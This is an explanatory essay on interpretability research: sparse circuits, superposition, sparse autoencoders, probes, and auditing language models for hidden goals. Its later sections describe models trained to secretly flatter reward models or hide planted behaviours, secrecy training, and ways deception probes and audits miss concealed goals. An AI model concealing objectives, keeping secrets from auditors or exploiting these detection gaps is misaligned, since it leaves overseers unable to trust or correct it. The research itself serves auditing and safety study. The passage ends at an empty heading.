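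Another approach is to make the model itself easier to analyze. OpenAI's paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes transformers trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each part of the network connects to only a few others.

To measure the effect, the researchers took a set of simple tasks and deleted as much of each model as they could while it still did the task. The remaining circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ("dense") models with a similar prediction error. Disabling only these circuits severely damaged performance. Unlike the name movers in GPT-2, they could not be fully replaced by the rest of the network.

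Sparse models are less capable than dense ones. They are also new models, so a readable circuit in one doesn't directly explain a model that people already use. The researchers have tried to get around this second problem by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two at each layer. If this works well, researchers could study the sparse model to learn about the dense one. A familiar doubt would remain, because two models can produce the same outputs while computing them differently.

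*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) went further and asked whether people can explain single weights. It tested a sparse model trained on code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a dense model with about 70 million parameters. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, a far larger share than in the dense models. This is the closest that work on language models has come to the standard set by Olah's work on curves, which explained the weights as well as the neurons. But the sparse models were designed for the purpose and were small or specialised. One weight can also belong to several circuits and do something different in each, so a good explanation from one task needs checking in others.

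### Automation

In 2021 Olah called automation "a good fallback", though it was not his favourite option. His objection was partly aesthetic, because he liked the idea of people understanding things for themselves. He also worried that the proposals he had heard combined immature ideas about alignment and circuits, which would create many ways to fail.

Automation nevertheless became the main way of working on large models. Filan had correctly expected that manual inspection of weights and neurons would not scale. Training finds the millions of features in a transcoder, and a program decides which edges of an attribution graph to keep. Other programs search for circuits directly. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues noted in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) that earlier programs of this kind relied on slow searches or inaccurate approximations. Their method treats the search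 as an optimisation problem in which an algorithm learns which connections it can delete.

Such programs are much better at finding circuits than at explaining them. Researchers have begun to use language models as agents that propose explanations and run experiments to test them, which should in principle remove the need for a thousand analysts. It is hard to know how well this works. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the GPT-2 circuit for Mary and John, including its main groups of heads, as a published result. An agent that appears to discover this circuit may therefore only be recalling the literature. Testing agents on circuits nobody has described would avoid this problem, but there would be no known answer to grade them against.

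Detailed work also still relies on old models. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, published in May 2026, investigated why GPT-2 small sometimes gets the Mary and John task wrong. GPT-2 was seven years old by then, and the strongest models were far larger. The paper gives sensible reasons for choosing this model and task: the answer is a single token, the model gets some prompts right and others wrong, and researchers can compare new findings with what they already know about the circuit. But these are also reasons why success there may not carry over to other tasks.

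### More researchers

The field did grow. According to *Curve Circuits*, more than 600 people belonged in January 2021 to the chat channel where Olah's team discussed circuits. Anyone could join, though, and most members were probably following the work without doing any. By 2025 the review by Sharkey and colleagues had 29 authors from 19 organisations, including companies, universities and non-profits. These numbers measure different things and so don't give a growth rate, but they show that serious work no longer depended on one team.

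Outsiders also gained better tools when Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that lets anyone build attribution graphs for popular models with public weights. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations then published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, by the company Goodfire, independently repeated the method on a task in which a model has to produce a number larger than a given number. Its best replacement model matched the original model's next token 59% of the time, consistent with Anthropic's results.

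Olah imagined 1,000 auditors going through important models systematically, but researchers have spread out over many models, methods and questions. Most researchers also cannot examine the strongest commercial models, because the companies keep the weights private. Adding more people would be of limited help while the methods leave most prompts unexplained.

### Explaining a behaviour and understanding a model

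Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal. Wang's team met the weaker part of this definition when it used the GPT-2 circuit to write sentences that confused the model. But the explanation was narrow. The team had worked with 15 sentence templates, and the extra mention of Mary in the confusing sentences caused heads to attend to tokens in a way the analysis did not cover. An attribution graph is narrower still, because it describes one output for one prompt.

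Even a million such explanations would not rule out a mechanism that becomes active only on a prompt nobody has tried. Olah hoped instead that researchers would understand small portions of a network rigorously and gradually extend that understanding. In his 2023 talk he guessed that any interesting network would be harder to reverse engineer than the Linux kernel, but thought it might be extremely difficult rather than impossible.

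Ameisen and his co-authors tried to move beyond single prompts by studying the weights between transcoder features, which stay the same whatever the input. This worked for adding small numbers. Features for producing a number that ends in 5 receive input from features for sums such as 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. Most other connections were hard to understand, partly because a weight can be large even when it plays no real role, since the model packs many features into the same space. Much of the influence between features also passes through attention heads, whose patterns the method does not explain.

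The researchers considered ignoring weights between features that are never active together. This would remove many of the meaningless connections, but it would also remove those through which one feature always keeps another inactive. A safety auditor would especially want to know about these, because the suppressed feature might matter if the suppression ever fails.

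## How much of a model can sparse dictionary methods explain?

By 2020 Olah's team knew that studying InceptionV1 one neuron at a time did not suit its polysemantic neurons, such as one that responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. Feature visualisation of that neuron produces eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which suggests that it is not detecting some subtle property they share. The team considered such neurons a major challenge because they make circuits harder to interpret. A weight between two neurons is fairly easy to read if each neuron has one meaning, but if each has five, the weight stands for 25 possible connections and its value does not show which of them matter.

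"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (2020) proposed two possible remedies for polysemantic neurons. Researchers might "unfold" a trained network, turning these neurons into a larger number of pure features, or they might find a way to train networks in which such neurons never form. Another finding suggested that the second remedy would have a drawback. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects only cars, but in the next layer it spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, presumably because this frees neurons for more important tasks. Later layers can still tell the two apart as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

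### Three features in two neurons

This packing of extra features into a layer is superposition, and a small example shows why it can pay. Suppose a layer has two neurons, but the network would do better if it kept track of three features, each either present (1) or absent (0). Call their values x₁, x₂ and x₃. The network can give each feature its own direction in the plane, with 120 degrees between any two:

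d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's activations are the sum x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + x₃d₃, so the first neuron's activation is x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃. It depends on all three features, so a researcher who studied that neuron alone would find it polysemantic.

A later layer can recover a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and setting negative results to zero. The table shows the recovered values.

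| Features present | Activations | Totals for features 1, 2, 3 | After removing negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only feature 1 is present, the other two directions each pick up −0.5. This unwanted signal is called interference, and here it does no harm because the last step removes it. When two features are present, each comes out at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel out, and the layer looks the same as when none are.

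The alternative is to give features 1 and 2 a neuron each and ignore feature 3. Suppose each feature is present 1% of the time, independently of the others. The average squared error, summed over the three features, is then 0.01 for the network that ignores feature 3 and about 0.00015 for the one that stores all three. If each feature is present half the time, the errors are 0.5 and about 0.56. Superposition therefore reduces the error when features are rare but increases it when they are common.

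Larger layers have room for many more features. A layer of n neurons has only n directions that are exactly perpendicular to each other, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, and features stored in those directions barely interfere with each other.

### What the toy models showed

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated that ordinary training finds arrangements like this one. They generated artificial data with known features, then trained a tiny network to squeeze the features into a smaller layer and recover them:

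x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of feature values, each column of W is one feature's direction, b is a list of biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimised the squared error on each feature, weighted by an importance the researchers assigned to it.

With five features and a layer of two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how rare they were. When they were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of features pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon. Without the ReLU, which removes negative interference, the network never stored more features than the layer had dimensions. Slightly negative biases also helped by cancelling small positive interference.

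The network switched abruptly between ignoring a feature, storing it in superposition and giving it a dimension of its own. Elhage and colleagues found this hopeful because it suggested that superposition might disappear completely under some conditions. They also showed that a network can compute with features in superposition. A network with 40 neurons learned to compute the absolute values of up to 100 numbers, provided that few were nonzero at once. In some of these networks, a typical neuron had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. Such a neuron seems to respond to a single feature when it is strongly active and to several when it is weakly active, as many neurons in real language models do.

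*Toy Models of Superposition* showed that superposition is possible and worthwhile in toy networks, but said it was very unclear how far its results applied to real ones. The results did fit some known facts about real networks, such as InceptionV1 having more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are more specific and therefore probably rarer.

The forum post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* pointed out that neurons can also be polysemantic for reasons other than superposition. A small network can multiply x by y by computing (x + y)² − (x − y)² and dividing by four. Each neuron then responds to a mixture of x and y, although the network has more neurons than quantities to represent. Mixed neurons may even form by accident. *Spectral Superposition* (2026), a theoretical paper, cites an argument by Lecomte and colleagues that training can settle on them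 even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. The post's author still thought superposition probably caused a substantial part of the polysemanticity observed. When a layer is polysemantic but has fewer features than neurons, rotating its activations to a better set of axes is enough to separate the features, but no rotation can do this under superposition.

Elhage and colleagues cared about superposition mainly because of safety. They thought that being able to list all of a model's features would help enormously in becoming confident that it will never deliberately deceive anyone. If every feature had its own neuron, listing the neurons would be enough. Superposition makes this impossible, and it also makes simpler checks unreliable. An auditor might compare a model's activations with those on known examples of deception, but in superposition unrelated features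 can have overlapping directions, so a resemblance may not indicate deception.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

By 2023 several groups were trying to decompose real networks with sparse autoencoders. They included a team at Anthropic and an independent team, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, who published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024). The researchers first run the network on a large amount of text and record one layer's activations on each token. They then train a much simpler, two-part network on these recordings.

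The encoder takes a list of activations x and calculates how active each entry in a long dictionary should be:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

The weights eᵢ and the bias cᵢ belong to entry i. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the layer has neurons. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations by adding up the directions dᵢ of the active entries, each multiplied by its activity, plus a fixed bias b:

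x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … 

Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce a loss with two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity that pushes most entries to zero, and λ sets its strength. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the direction, the autoencoder could lower the penalty by making activities tiny and directions long. Training uses no labels. Afterwards, a person or a language model looks at the text on which an entry is most active and proposes a description of that entry.

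Researchers usually call the entries "features", but an entry need not correspond to anything the network uses as a unit. The loss rewards accurate and economical descriptions of activations, and doesn't measure whether an entry is meaningful or whether the network uses it. In the three-feature example, a dictionary with the three correct directions would describe the activations (0.5, 0.87) as feature 1 plus feature 2, at a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with a spare fourth entry halfway between them could use that entry alone, at a penalty of λ. If features 1 and 2 often occur together, training will therefore tend to create an entry for the pair, even though the network stored them separately.

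### From a tiny transformer to GPT-4

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tested sparse dictionary learning on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 entries on eight billion recorded activations, and studied one with 4,096 entries most closely.

One dictionary entry responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which this entry is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No neuron is equivalent to it, and the neuron whose activity matches it best responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. Setting the entry to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. This result is especially informative because the autoencoder was trained only on the activations, with no information about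 how the rest of the model used them.

The team also checked whether such entries reflected the text more than the model. A dictionary trained on a copy of the transformer with shuffled weights mostly produced entries for single tokens, and the team could make little sense of the rest. Training had evidently given the real model structure that does not come from the text alone.

Bricken and colleagues estimated coverage by feeding the reconstructed activations back into the transformer and measuring how much worse its predictions became. The 4,096-entry dictionary recovered 79% of the MLP layer's benefit, and the largest dictionary recovered 94.5%. They warned against reading much into these percentages, partly because each further gain might require many more entries than the last.

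The percentages also measure reconstruction rather than explanation, because the decoder uses the exact activity of every entry, including weak activity that no description accounts for. A stricter test would write a description of each entry, predict the activities from the descriptions alone, and rebuild the activations from those predictions. The team considered this, but estimated that doing it the simple way for 100,000 entries on one passage of 4,096 tokens would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices. People could therefore explain less than 79% of even this tiny model, though how much less is unknown.

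In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model at the time. On a typical token, fewer than 300 entries were active.

Some entries were abstract. One responds to errors in computer code, including division by zero and the misspelled variable "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers forced it to be highly active on correct code, the model produced a false error message. When they forced it strongly negative on faulty code, the model gave the answer the code would have produced without the fault. Another entry responds to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to pictures of it, although the dictionary had been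 trained only on text. When the researchers forced this entry to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

Single neurons could not have provided most of these entries. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that for 82% of a random sample of entries, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the entry. Claude 3 Opus, a stronger model used as a judge, also found randomly chosen entries easier to explain than randomly chosen neurons. This partly answers Olah's 2021 worry about features spread faintly across many neurons, since a search over all directions can find some features that inspecting single neurons would miss.

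A few weeks later Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published a dictionary of 16 million entries for GPT-4. Their autoencoder keeps only a fixed number of the most active entries on each token, so it needs no penalty on activity. When they replaced GPT-4's activations at one point in the network with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

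This can't be compared directly with Anthropic's much better-sounding 94.5%, because the two figures are on different scales. A language model's prediction error falls slowly as the computing power used to train it grows, so a small rise in error corresponds to a large loss of computing power. OpenAI's scale is more informative for a strong model. Two generations of models may differ only slightly in average prediction error, but that difference reflects everything the newer one can do that the older one couldn't. A reconstruction that loses a few percent may therefore lose most of the abilities that make the model worth inspecting.

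### What the dictionaries leave out

Templeton and colleagues reported that their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in Sonnet's activations. The remaining variance, up to 35%, could be noise that the model doesn't use, or it could reflect concepts missing from the dictionary.

Even the largest dictionary lacked some concepts that the model could recall. Sonnet can list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found entries for only about 60% of them. Concepts that appeared more often in the training text were more likely to have an entry, and the researchers estimated that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working entries. This is a problem for safety, because a plan to deceive the developers may be among the rarest things a model represents.

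Larger dictionaries helped less than their size suggests. About 2% of entries in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest were "dead", meaning that they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The largest dictionary had eight times as many entries as the middle one but only a little over four times as many live ones, around 12 million. Templeton and colleagues expected better training methods to reduce the share of dead entries. OpenAI kept most of its entries alive but still thought that a full map of a frontier model might need billions or trillions of entries.

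Testing whether a dictionary entry is reliable is also hard. Templeton and colleagues could measure specificity, which is whether the concept is present when the entry is active, but had more trouble with sensitivity, which is whether the entry is active whenever the concept is present. An auditor needs sensitivity to establish that a model is *not* deceiving anyone. The published examples mostly concern specificity, so they make the method look more useful for such audits than it is.

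Average scores can also mislead because some dictionary entries are active far more often than others. These scores usually come from checking how well people or models can describe randomly chosen entries. Smith and colleagues pointed out that a dictionary can therefore score well on average while its most frequently active entries make little sense.

#### Which entries are the right ones?

As a dictionary grows, its entries split into more specific ones. Bricken and colleagues found one entry for base64, a code that represents data as strings of letters and digits, in their 512-entry dictionary. Their 4,096-entry dictionary has three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for base64 strings that encode ordinary text, which puzzled the researchers at first. A still larger dictionary has more base64 entries.

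They thought this was mostly good news. If similar features lie close together, a small dictionary gives a summary and a large one gives the details, like maps at different scales, and nobody has to find the correct number of entries. The base64 case supports this view, since the third entry revealed a distinction the researchers had not thought of.

But entries do not always divide neatly. In 2024, David Chanin and colleagues described a problem they called feature absorption. In one of their examples, an entry seems to detect words that start with S but is inactive on "short", because the direction of a separate entry for "short" has absorbed the information about the first letter. The penalty on activity encourages this, since it is lower for one active entry than for two. This is more dangerous for an auditor than splitting, because the general entry looks pure on every example where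 it is active, and only someone who already knows where it should be active would notice the gaps. An entry for "deceiving the user" might likewise miss a particular kind of deception.

The entries in a dictionary also depend on the random starting values used in training. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and varied only those values. For dictionaries with about 131,000 entries, only around 30% of the entries were shared between runs. Bricken and colleagues had earlier compared two separately trained transformers and found that the Arabic entry from one closely matched an entry from the other, with a correlation of 0.91. Both results can hold if prominent features like Arabic script recur across runs while the rest of a large dictionary is one of many possible ways to divide up the same activations. In that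 case, even a very long list of entries would not be the complete list of features that Elhage and colleagues wanted.

### Against a simple probe

By 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team wanted to know whether dictionaries were useful for anything that people could not already do more easily by other means. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were an important advance, it should not be hard to find a practical task on which they beat simple methods. The team chose the task of detecting harmful intent in requests to the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

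The researchers' baseline was a linear probe, a list of weights that is learned from labelled examples and multiplied by the activations to produce a score for "harmful" or "harmless". They compared it with a similar classifier trained to use only a few of the dictionary's entries. They expected this restriction to help on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that relies on a few real concepts should be less easily fooled by accidental patterns.

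The test was deliberately tricky. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, wording meant to get around a model's refusals. Some harmless requests were only to count the words in a harmful text. The final test used kinds of jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training, such as a request to repeat a text in capitals.

The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt. A classifier using one dictionary entry could not fit the training examples. With about 20 entries, it fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but it did distinctly worse on the new kinds. Training the dictionary further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe trained on the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on the new prompts than one trained on the original activations. The reconstruction had therefore lost information about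 harmful intent, a concept that developers care about.

Smith and colleagues did not know why the probe detected harmful intent better than the sparse autoencoder did. The autoencoder might have failed to learn a concept that the model has, or the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe succeeded by combining many others. The team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in them.

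The result is better evidence for Shah's 2019 forecast, that human concepts would become easier to find, than for sparse dictionary methods. A probe, which takes very little compute, found a direction that tracks harmful intent even when it is disguised in different ways. This shows that the model contains the information, but not whether or how the model uses it.

The team acknowledged that one study of one concept would not justify abandoning a method. It was also influenced by other research, including Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared dictionary-based probes with simple baselines on many datasets and under difficult conditions. The dictionary-based probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of standard methods brought no consistent improvement. Dictionaries had at first seemed promising for spotting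 accidental patterns and poor-quality data, but simple methods did about as well. The two studies are not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

Kantamneni and his co-authors had wanted the dictionaries to beat the baselines. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how their promising results repeatedly disappeared when they looked harder for a strong baseline. That should lower confidence in other positive results that lack a strong baseline. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* lists several such results, including the use of dictionary entries to remove bias from a classifier, and notes that each came from a single case, with baselines of varying quality.

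### What the defenders reply

The most persuasive reply is that probing is the wrong test of dictionaries. A probe needs labelled examples, so somebody must already know what to look for, whereas a dictionary offers a list of candidate concepts to someone who does not. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that the negative results concern acting on known concepts, and that sparse autoencoders remain useful for discovering unknown ones. Smith and colleagues partly agreed, and still expected dictionaries to help with exploring mysterious failures. Their dictionaries had quickly revealed that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, for instance in whether they ended in a bracket, and that an ordinary probe could have exploited the difference.

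This defence suits the safety problem well, because nobody has labelled examples of a future model's hidden goal, but it has two weaknesses. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could reveal accidental patterns as well. Missing entries also do the most damage in discovery, because a researcher who finds nothing strange cannot tell whether the model is harmless or the dictionary is incomplete.

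Defenders can also point to better designs. "Matryoshka" autoencoders require the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations without the rest, so general entries must keep working after specialised ones appear. Smith and colleagues thought these had made substantial progress against absorption. Other variants round weak activity down to zero. Reconstruction is much easier to measure than usefulness, but Kantamneni and colleagues warned that progress on reconstruction may be a poor guide to progress on usefulness.

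In December 2025, DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a large public collection of autoencoders and transcoders for its Gemma 3 models. Sparse dictionary methods are still a standard tool in 2026, used alongside probes to explore models and propose explanations that other experiments can test. This is a real achievement, but a much smaller one than the complete list of features that researchers hoped for in 2022. It is also unclear how the published results apply to the most capable models of 2026, because the detailed figures for Claude and GPT-4 come from models that are at least two years old.

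### The fate of the two remedies

The hope of unfolding a network has come partly true. Dictionaries turn mixed neurons into purer units in models far larger than InceptionV1, and changing these units often has the expected effect on behaviour. But the unfolded version does not meet Goh's standard of a readable replacement that loses no accuracy. The GPT-4 dictionary replaced the activations at only one point in the network and fell far short on accuracy alone, leaving aside whether all 16 million entries were readable.

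The other remedy, training networks without polysemantic neurons, has done worse. In 2022 Elhage and other Anthropic researchers tried softmax linear units, which discourage a network from spreading a feature across many neurons. The method multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax weight, so an input much larger than the others gets almost all the weight. In a group of four neurons with inputs 4, 0, 0 and 0, the first neuron keeps an activation of about 3.8. With inputs of 1, 1, 1 and 1, each neuron keeps only 0.25. The method therefore preserves most of a feature that relies on one neuron and suppresses most of a feature spread over four.

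On a quick inspection, the share of neurons that seemed to have a clear meaning rose from 35% to 60%. But the networks performed worse until the researchers added a step that rescales the activations, which lets faint activations grow back. The team suspected that the method had made some features easier to see by hiding others. An auditor could be worse off with such a model because it would look more transparent without being so.

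Elhage and colleagues wrote in *Toy Models of Superposition* that removing superposition might be fairly achievable, though it would greatly reduce performance. Even a weak model without superposition would have been a useful research tool. A year later Anthropic had given up on this approach. Bricken and colleagues had trained a network in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which makes superposition impossible, and the neurons were still polysemantic.

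Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes in design could not produce a language model made entirely of pure neurons, which each respond to a single feature. They explained why with a network that has one neuron, which is either on or off. The text contains four equally common features, A, B, C and D, and each is always followed by its own token. If the neuron is on only for A, the network predicts perfectly after A and must guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The mixed neuron has the lower loss, and language models are trained to reduce this kind of loss.

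The argument assumes that the network keeps its ordinary training objective and has too few neurons for its features. It does not exclude models that are partly easier to understand but less capable as a result, such as OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers. Elhage and colleagues had thought that designs which activate only a few specialised blocks of neurons for each token might lose less capability. Such a network can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation, so fewer features need to share neurons.

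## Can inspection now reveal whether a model has a hidden goal?

Elhage and colleagues wanted a complete list of a model's features partly because an auditor could use it to rule out deception. Nobody has such a list for a large model. An auditor might still find a particular hidden goal, since that requires much less than a complete list. Researchers have become noticeably better at finding hidden goals since 2021, but they still cannot show that a model has none.

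Yudkowsky's 2021 test was whether tools could tell if an AI was "plotting to kill us or not". One good piece of evidence would be enough to show that it was, but showing that it wasn't would amount to certifying the whole model, even if the model was working against the auditor. Yudkowsky expected a model to do this, arguing in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* that very intelligent systems would tend to hide what they were doing because concealment is useful for so many different goals. In 2019, Olah had the more modest hope that audits would reliably catch flaws somebody had planted.

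### The Clarity team's game

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger describes the auditing game that Olah's team played at OpenAI. One researcher modifies a working image network, for example so that it classifies any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher has to work out exactly what changed. This auditor may use interpretability tools but may not look at the images the network gets wrong. Without that restriction, the auditor could find the change from a large enough collection of test images, and the game would be a poor test of the tools.

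The game makes a vague question measurable, because the person who planted the flaw knows the answer. But the auditor knows there is a flaw to find, which is not true of a real audit, and the network does nothing to resist. Hubinger's summary includes this second limit, describing interpretability as a second chance for developers only as long as the AI isn't actively trying to deceive the tools.

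The dog-and-cat network has a backdoor, meaning that it behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger. Benchmarks have since tested whether tools can recover planted triggers from networks. This is a fair test of search, and a hard one if the trigger is rare, but a trigger is much simpler than a goal. A model might pursue a goal in many ways, including some that the person who planted it never thought of.

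### A language model that flattered its graders

In March 2025, Anthropic's "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" applied the game to language models and their goals. Developers often train chatbots using reward models, separate models that score answers in place of human judges. Anthropic's researchers trained a model to believe that reward models have a fixed set of odd preferences, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate or answers that recommend bottled water. They also trained it to cater to these preferences and conceal that it was doing so.

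Teams who did not know the model's objective then had to find it. Some could examine the model's internals, while others could only question it. Three of the four teams succeeded, according to the review of earlier games in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This was an achievement, because the model had been trained to conceal its objective. But four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access contributed, and the same people cannot repeat the game once they know the answer.

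To get around this, Anthropic gave the same challenge to AI agents, which it could run as often as it liked. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes an agent that can talk to the model, search its training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. Under realistic conditions, it found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Its main weakness was sticking to an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and used another process to combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

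Winning depended mainly on interpretability tools and searching the training data. In one run, the agent used interpretability tools to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often. When it then asked for travel advice about Switzerland, the model suggested packing bottled water, which confirmed the guess. The agent would have been unlikely to find this lead without the tools. Using them to find leads and ordinary conversation to check them makes sense, because a lead does not have to be reliable if it is easy to check.

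It works less well when the model would act on the goal only rarely, or only after release, because the auditor may have no conversation in which to confirm the lead. The researchers also acknowledged that they developed and tested their agents on the same game, which may have inflated the results.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Testing one model with one hidden objective provides little evidence about auditing in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

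The researchers planted each behaviour by training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on invented documents that described it. Many of the models admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. One version of this training used example answers that kept the secret, and a tougher version also penalised answers that revealed it. The two ways of planting a behaviour and two ways of teaching secrecy produced four models for each of the 14 behaviours.

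An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each investigation it could make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. Using only ordinary conversation, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

The best tools took the model out of its usual role rather than looking inside it. One had the model continue a piece of raw text instead of answering a user, another had it write the user's next message, and a third supplied the opening words of its reply. Each tool helped the agent little when the agent had to operate it alone, but success rose to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6% respectively once a second AI model generated many varied inputs.

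The interpretability tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but on the models with tougher secrecy training, the agent did slightly worse with them than with conversation alone. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall. Adding a direction to the model's activations to make it more honest did harm, because the altered model often confessed to faults it did not have, which sent the agent after false leads.

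Interpretability tools sometimes helped. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. Conversation alone uncovered this in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder raised that to 8 by showing features related to regulation and criticism of government, but two of the tools that did not examine the model's internals uncovered it in 15. For the model that praised only Anthropic's researchers, no interpretability tool helped. Having the model write the user's messages exposed the behaviour almost every time, because it kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic.

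These results look hard to reconcile with the 2025 game, in which interpretability was one of the keys to winning. One explanation is that the 2025 agents could also search the training data. Another is that researchers planted the goal through descriptive documents, a method that came from the 2025 game and turned out to make models much easier to audit. This may account for some of the earlier success. On the models that learned from demonstrations and had the tougher secrecy training, success averaged 22.2% across all the tools, and no tool improved on plain conversation by more than about two percentage points.

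The agent also contributed to the failures. When one model cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder revealed features for the format of competition problems, a strong clue, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and missed it. In two thirds of the runs that offered the raw-text tool, the agent never used it. Sheshadri and his co-authors thought that more capable agents might need less help to use their tools well, though that would not help when a tool provides no clue.

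At these success rates, a clean audit would make a hidden goal less likely but would not rule it out. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and a tool finds such goals 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the tool finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4.5%. With a 22% success rate, it falls only to about 8%. These figures are generous for two reasons. *AuditBench* did not test models without planted behaviours, so it gives no false alarm rate. It also warns that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise gradually across a model.

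### Lie detectors made from activations

Linear probes, which worked well for detecting harmful requests, are also the most natural candidates for detecting deception. A researcher trains a probe on a model's activations from when it was honest and when it was deceptive, then treats any score above a chosen threshold as a sign of deception.

Probes take little enough compute to run on every conversation, and they can work well. Sheshadri and colleagues cite 2024 work in which probes detected the misbehaviour of models with planted triggers. But a probe can succeed on every example a researcher has and fail on the next one. For example, a layer might have two activations, one that is 1 when the model is deceiving somebody and 0 otherwise, and another that is 2 when the wording is convoluted and 0 otherwise. If the honest answers in the researcher's examples happen to be plain and the deceptive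 ones convoluted, the two groups are at (0, 0) and (1, 2).

The direction from the honest examples to the deceptive ones gives the weights 1 and 2. Honest examples then score 0 and deceptive ones score 5, so a threshold of 2.5 separates them. An honest but convoluted answer, at (0, 2), scores 4, and the probe flags it. A deceptive answer in plain language, at (1, 0), scores 1 and passes. A researcher who had thought of this could fix it by adding honest examples with convoluted wording. But real layers have thousands of activations, and the researcher would have to think of every such coincidence in advance.

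More test cases help only if they resemble the deception a probe needs to detect. If a probe catches all of 300 deceptive answers, we can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of deceptive answers drawn from the same source. But nobody knows how to sample deceptive answers from a future model whose deception has not yet been detected.

As with harmful requests, a probe cannot show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. A model processing a novel about a swindler presumably represents deception too. The probe cannot distinguish this from the model's own plan to deceive unless the probe's training examples happened to separate the two.

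### A game the auditors lost

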